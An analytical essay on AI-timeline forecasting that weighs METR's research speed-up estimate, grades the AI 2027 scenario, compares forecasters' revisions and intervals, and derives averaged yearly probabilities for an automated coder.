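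Much depends on where the true figure lies in METR's range. At the low end, 80% of the increase gives a speed-up of 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, as Zvi reports. Outsiders have little evidence for placing the figure within the range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

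Besides the 1.7, the update uses several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from staff reports of their own productivity. Among runs of the full model that matched METR's finding, the median date was February 2027. That date deserves the least trust, because the model had just failed to predict the finding.

The 2025 revisions moved dates later because people found mistakes in the models, and the 2026 revisions moved them earlier mostly because AI improved faster than the models had predicted. Zvi complains that many of the people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier. His complaint has some merit, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, and Kokotajlo's last three revisions all went the same way. But three revisions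 would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence that he was slow to react.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario describes AI's progress in detail from 2025 through 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. The overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%, meaning that reality took ten months to make the progress the scenario made in six and a half. The figure rose to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

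Kokotajlo turns the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. His formula puts the scenario's automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder takes 32 months and arrives in December 2027. At 75% it arrives in August 2027, and at 90% in March 2027.

The overall grade depends on how the individual grades are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% in February, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second approach worse, but the choice moves the date by several months. Some of the later rise came from changes in method. In August the team stopped counting its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions, and dropped a prediction about a Chinese company's compute for lack of data.

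A more serious problem is that the measure closest to the research threshold is the hardest to grade. In August, AI's contribution to software research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of what that contribution had been at the start. In November, after METR's report, the same team judged that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The actual speed-up can't have changed that much in three months. Most of the change must be in the forecasters' estimates of a quantity that nobody outside the companies can measure.

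The formula also assumes a constant ratio, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to reduce it. Naam finds that AI's reliability on OpenAI's real research work has fallen further behind the scenario's path since June, and this would not show up in revenue or benchmark scores.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found a similar pace for the first few months. Essentially everything the scenario had predicted would happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario therefore took six months in reality, a pace of 83%, though these were also the easiest predictions to verify.

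A grade below 100% is evidence that the scenario was too aggressive, but not that Lifland's own forecast was. His April 2025 median of 2030 was about five years away, compared with 21 months in the scenario, so it implied progress at about a third of the scenario's pace. The actual pace of 70% to 90% was much faster than he had expected.

### How other forecasters did

Most other people also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares about 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

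Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and his answers were higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

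He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise from a low base. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow benchmark progress, but they are weaker evidence about his intervals. The outcomes for three of his five formal forecasts have stayed within them. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time, even if the questions were unrelated. These questions were closely related, since one surge in AI ability would raise the answers to most of them.

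Forecasters underestimated AI progress in some areas but not others. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and Kokotajlo's prediction was too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. They most underestimated progress on work that a program or a proof can check, which includes much of coding but a smaller part of research.

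Forecasts for broader kinds of AI have been steadier. Metaculus's date for a general AI system moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026, then moved back by one month between March and July. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for an automated coder at least two years earlier.

### Where the published intervals are too narrow

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder was as likely as not to arrive after late 2029. By August, he gave that only about a one-in-eight chance. Because his forecast changed that much in eight months, his interval should allow for it to change again. His August interval is 39 months wide, which leaves little room for that.

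Lifland's interval is more than 43 years wide, but nearly all of that width is on the late side. The early end is only 31 months before his median. Within three months, his median had moved close to that early end, and the extra decades on the late side were irrelevant to this shift.

A long late tail is reasonable. Suppose that in January 2027 an automated coder is three years away at the expected pace, but slower growth in chips and staff halves the pace of progress from the start of 2029. The automated coder then arrives in January 2031. If AI improves twice as fast as expected, it arrives in July 2028, before the slowdown. If AI improves half as fast as expected, it arrives in January 2037. A twofold error in the pace moves the date 2.5 years earlier in one direction and 6 years later in the other.

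A reader asked one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. He replied that it should on average, but that if AI progress turned out slower than expected, the forecasters might become less confident, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years. Part of the probability on late dates also reflects the chance that current methods lack something essential, in which case extrapolation would not help predict the dates.

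However, the exact end of the tail means very little. The end of Lifland's April 2025 interval changed from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication. His late end for the automated coder moved from 2085 to 2070 in eight months, and no evidence about today's AI could justify choosing one of those years over the other. The chance that the threshold is still unmet in 2035 is more informative.

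### Allowing for mistakes in the model

Lifland usually adds time to allow for possible model error. In April 2025 his final median was one to two years later than his preferred model's, and in December he added about a year and a half. He has defended this by saying that his original forecast of 2030 now looks more accurate than the model's date of December 2028.

That defence compared one forecast with another, since neither date had arrived, and it looks weaker now. If an automated coder arrives by 2027, as he now expects, the uncorrected model's date will have been closer than his adjusted one. His December addition also moved his forecast further from every one he has made since.

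The mistakes found so far have biased the dates in both directions. The 2025 coding error and the omission of diminishing returns made the dates too early, while METR's findings suggest that the December model set AI's early help too low and its dates too late. Unforeseen obstacles justify somewhat later dates, because an extra task that AI must learn can only cause delay. General doubt about a model is better expressed by widening the range on both sides.

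Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, instead lowered his model's probabilities because he thought them too confident. He reduced the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his worries was that AI systems' judgement or alignment might improve more slowly than their technical skill and limit their usefulness.

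The size of his cut is easy to defend. It is equivalent to trusting the model with 75% probability and otherwise giving the automated coder a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

A one-in-four chance that a model this new is badly wrong seems, if anything, too low. But the cut allows only for the model being too fast. The surprise in November was in the other direction, so he could not have prepared for it with this kind of allowance.

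### A defensible range

One way to allow for errors in both directions is to average the probabilities of forecasters who disagree. The resulting range reflects their disagreement as well as each person's own doubts. The table shows this average for the August forecasts. Where a forecaster did not publish a probability for a date, it is interpolated from their published percentiles on a logarithmic scale of time since August 2026.

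| Automated coder by the start of | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 56% | 35% | 21% | 37% |
| 2029 | 78% | 50% | 38% | 55% |
| 2030 | 88% | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| 2035 | 99% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| 2050 | over 99% | 90% | 83% | 91% |

The average has a median in autumn 2028 and an 80% interval from early 2027 to the late 2040s. It still understates the uncertainty somewhat, because all three forecasters use the same model.

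The forecast should therefore give METR's findings partial weight. The middle column of the next table shows assumed probabilities if METR's estimate is roughly right and the pace continues. They are consistent with the November view that even a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The last column gives equal weight to these probabilities and the August average.

| Automated coder by the start of | August average | If METR is roughly right | Equal weights |
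|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 37% | 65% | 51% |
| 2029 | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| 2030 | 66% | 92% | 79% |
| 2035 | 82% | 98% | 90% |

With equal weights, the 80% interval runs from early 2027 to the start of 2035. The late end moves to about 2040 if METR's result gets a quarter of the weight, and to about 2032 if it gets three quarters. So a defensible interval is five to thirteen years wide, several times narrower than Lifland's in August but wider than Kokotajlo's. It is also compatible with Zvi's view that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

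These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If there were a one-in-four chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would halve the probability for 2030, that probability would fall from 79% to 69%. Forecasters are probably worst at predicting slowdowns of this kind. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects politics to increasingly influence how AI develops, which would make forecasts of dates less reliable even if technical forecasts improve.

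There is no comparable series of forecasts for a threefold acceleration of AI research. The pilot survey's medians of 20% and 8% for such an acceleration before 2029 date from August 2025 and now look low. The Epoch index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen 14 or 15 points a year since. If METR is right that Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as the recent trend, the company is gaining about 27 points a year, more than three times the rate before April 2024. But that earlier rate covers only part of the survey's 2018–2024 baseline, METR's estimate covers only one company, and the faster pace would have to last two years.

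### A probability for each year

A median doesn't show which years are most likely. In April 2025 the models' medians ranged from 2027 to 2032, but Lifland and Jurkovic noted that 2027 was among the most likely years in every model. A government that saw only the 2032 median might have concluded that it had seven years to prepare.

Medians can also make small changes of opinion look large. In Lifland's August forecast, each of the years just after 2030 adds about 3.6 percentage points to the cumulative probability. If he had lowered that cumulative probability by 7 points across those years, his median would have moved two years later. The same drop would have moved Kokotajlo's median by only about three months, because his probability was concentrated around late 2027.

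With equal weights on the two cases above, the chance that an automated coder arrives is 51% by the end of 2027, 19% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and about 2% in each of the following five years, with 10% left for later or never. On these numbers, an automated coder will probably arrive soon, but if 2029 ends without one, the wait could be long.

Yearly probabilities are also easier to score than median dates. If an automated coder exists by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's August forecast of 56% has a squared error of 0.19 and Lifland's 21% has a squared error of 0.62. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.31 and 0.04. Lifland's August median of January 2030 could not be judged early or late for another two years.
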